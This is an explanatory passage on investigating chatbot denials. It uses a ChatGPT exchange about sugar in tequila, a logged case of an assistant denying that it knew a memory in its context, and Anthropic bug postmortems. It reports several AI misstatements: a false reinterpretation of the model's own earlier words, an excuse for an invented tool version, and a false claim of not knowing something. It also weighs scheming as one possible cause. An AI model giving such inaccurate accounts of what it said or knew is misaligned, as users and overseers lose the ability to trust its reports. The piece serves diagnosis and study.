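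ChatGPT's earlier words were almost certainly in its context when it repeated its claim about sugar content. The user had said only that tequila doesn't have any sugar, but ChatGPT reused its earlier phrase and the comparison to other types of alcohol, and correctly attributed the claim to its previous response. Its use of the phrase in the last reply doesn't show that its earlier words were in context, because the user had quoted the phrase by then.

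So the assistant wrote the statement and very probably had it in context when it gave its last reply. The accusation fails on the third claim, because ChatGPT never denied the words. It acknowledged them by writing "When I said that" and then disputed their meaning, as in the reply about the museum café.

It's a bad reinterpretation, though. The reply that contained the disputed statement also said that "the sugar in the tequila" could balance the tartness of the lime juice. ChatGPT's later explanation that it hadn't meant sweetness from sugar was therefore false, and the text that contradicted it was only a few messages up. The user was right to be annoyed and to think something had gone wrong, but ChatGPT didn't deny making the statement.

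The transcript doesn't show why ChatGPT responded this way. The user guessed that OpenAI had trained it to produce replies people like, and that people don't like an admission of error. Replies from other users suggest a general habit. One had caught ChatGPT inventing a version of a programming tool, and it said it hadn't intended to imply that the version existed. Since the same excuse appeared in conversations about both tequila and programming, it looks more like a learned formula than a plan to mislead the user about tequila.

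Another user argued with ChatGPT over whether plasma is the most common state of matter in the universe. After one reply, nothing the user tried got ChatGPT to concede. The user then regenerated that reply, and ChatGPT conceded on the new branch. This suggests that having already written a claim made ChatGPT more likely to defend it in later replies. One pair of branches is weak evidence, but it fits the tequila exchange, in which ChatGPT kept defending "sugar content" while agreeing that there was no sugar.

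### How long developers can go back

A developer may be able to check a record of the request instead of relying on estimates. OpenAI keeps API responses for 30 days by default, and during that time developers can view them on a logs page or fetch them through the API, unless they set `store` to false.

Outside stored conversations, the 30-day limit can remove a chatbot's statement before its later denial. Suppose an assistant makes a statement on March 1 and denies it on March 28. OpenAI's copy of the statement expires around March 31, while its copy of the denial lasts until late April. If the user takes a week to complain, the developer can retrieve only the denial from OpenAI.

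The risk is greatest for programs that chain replies together on OpenAI's servers, because a log of what they sent may not include the earlier conversation. Developers who expect complaints should save the full text themselves as each reply arrives.

### A denial with every request on file

One developer runs an assistant that searches its past conversations before each call to the model and puts the matches in a block of "relevant memories". Since November 2025, the program has saved the full context of every call, including that block.

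On August 16, 2026, the developer told the assistant about finishing a BlueDot Impact course on technical AI safety. At 21:03 on August 22, the developer mentioned the course again and added, in Italian, "I don't know if you knew that." The assistant replied that it hadn't known and that it had no memory of conversations before that session.

The log shows that the memory block for that call contained, word for word, the developer's sentence from August 16. The sentence had also been in the calls at 20:48 and 20:58. The block's contents were labeled as turns from earlier conversations, with each speaker marked, so the model's context included both the fact and a sign that it and the developer had talked before.

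That settles whether the words were present, so nobody needs to count tokens or guess at hidden instructions. This case differs from the painter's because the user wrote the earlier words, and the assistant denied knowing them rather than writing them. "I have no memory" is also true of the model in a narrow sense, but "I'm learning this now" was a false account of what was in its context.

The developer then looked for other cases. A text search of 88 calls with memories in the block found two possible denials, and reading them showed that one was a false match. That leaves one denial in 88 calls, or 1.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.03% to 6.2% if the calls were independent. The search may also have missed denials that were worded differently.

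The developer noticed that 1.1% falls within the range Yuan and colleagues reported for answers that contradict retrieved memories, but recognized that the match means little because this assistant denied having any memories rather than misstating one.

The developer offered four explanations and couldn't choose between them. Anyone with the saved request can test each one by changing one thing and replaying the call many times. The developer suggested moving the block and renaming it, and the other changes follow the same logic.

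| Explanation | What would have happened | What to change in the saved request |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The memory block was at the end of a long context, and the model didn't use it | Move the block |
| Classification | The model treated the block as something other than its own memory | Give the block a different name |
| Social formula | The model wrote a stock sentence, which the user's message invited | Delete "I don't know if you knew that" |
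| Scheming | The assistant had a reason not to admit what it knew | Remove the day's earlier conflict, but keep the memory |

That morning, another part of the system had recorded a refusal that never happened, and the assistant had treated the record as its own memory and added details. In the evening, the developer accidentally sent the assistant three draft messages saying that its option to opt out was suspended. The assistant objected to all three. The developer explained the mistake at 20:27, and they talked about other subjects until the course came up.

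Someone who suspects scheming can see a motive in those events, but the events also made the conversation long and dense, so the model may have overlooked the block. Whatever happened earlier, the invitation in the user's last sentence could have prompted the stock formula, and the label on the block could have confused the model. The log accurately records circumstances that fit each of these explanations, so a reader can't tell from it which one is right.

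The developer considers scheming the most interesting explanation and the least supported. That seems right, since it's hard to see what the assistant could have gained by denying that it knew about a course. It seems most likely that the assistant was repeating a stock formula, because the reply used a familiar chatbot disclaimer and the sentence before the denial led naturally to one. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and the log doesn't show it directly.

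Twenty hours after the denial, during a scheduled run with no user present, the assistant brought up the retrieved memories unprompted and said that they had discussed the subject before. So it could recognize a block of retrieved memories as a record of earlier conversations. This counts only somewhat against the classification explanation, because the rest of the context was different and a model may treat the same kind of text differently from one call to the next.

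Replays could reveal more, but the developer hadn't found a design that would separate the effects of attention and classification. An obvious attempt would combine two positions for the block with two names and replay each of the four versions 100 times. If denials fell only when the block moved, attention would be the better explanation. If they fell when the name changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a new name might change how the model classified the block or just make the block more noticeable.

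The developer also tried looking inside Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, because someone who can only use a model through an API can't do this. The developer placed the same memory record next to a set of rules that either agreed or conflicted with it. A probe, a simple program trained to read the model's internal numbers, distinguished the two cases with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

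In a control, the developer changed a rule that had nothing to do with the question. The probe should have scored 50% there but scored about 62%, so part of what it detected wasn't specific to the conflict. The experiment used a different model and addressed a different question, so it doesn't explain the denial on August 22, but it does illustrate a kind of evidence that even a complete request log lacks.

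### What the company can see

A company could combine a log like the developer's with knowledge of its own servers and model versions, but its rules may keep staff from reading the conversation. Anthropic tells people on its consumer plans that its employees can't access their conversations by default. Employees can see a conversation if the user agrees to share it when giving feedback. Otherwise, only designated members of the safety team can look, on a need-to-know basis, to enforce the usage policy.

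Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September of that year. It says that privacy controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, particularly interactions that users hadn't reported as feedback.

One of the bugs could sometimes make the software drop the most likely next token. Suppose the painter complained to a model that had turn 2 in its context and gave "Yes" the highest score as the first word of its reply. If the software dropped "Yes", the reply might begin with "No" and continue as a denial. Nobody outside the company could have found the cause.

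Replaying the prompt might not have helped, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it removed the faulty code as a precaution. If a Sonnet 4 user had received a false denial that August, even Anthropic might not have been able to tell whether this bug caused it.

Another bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages were then likely to go to the same wrong server. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

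A company's investigation can also confirm that users were right about a pattern. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes, which affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for developers, but not the API. Willison (2026) quotes the part about memory in a blog post with the same title. On March 26, Anthropic started clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug made it happen on every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

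Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20. Anyone who got a strange denial from Claude Code between those dates can now check whether the session had been idle for an hour beforehand. The bug removed reasoning but not messages, so it could explain a denial about what Claude had considered much better than a denial of something Claude had written in a reply. No transcript or shared link from that period would have revealed the bug.

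Outside experts can't easily check conversations in place of the company's staff. When Anthropic shares data about Claude conversations with research partners, it gives them descriptions of groups of similar conversations and the number in each group, but never the conversations themselves. That may be enough to study how often people complain about denials, but not to determine whether a particular denial was false.

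A user who wants Anthropic to look into a particular reply should therefore report it with the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps or the `/bug` command in Claude Code. Letting Anthropic use one's chats to improve Claude doesn't serve the same purpose. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates those chats from the user's ID before anyone reviews them, so a reviewer who came across the painter's conversation wouldn't know whose complaint it was.
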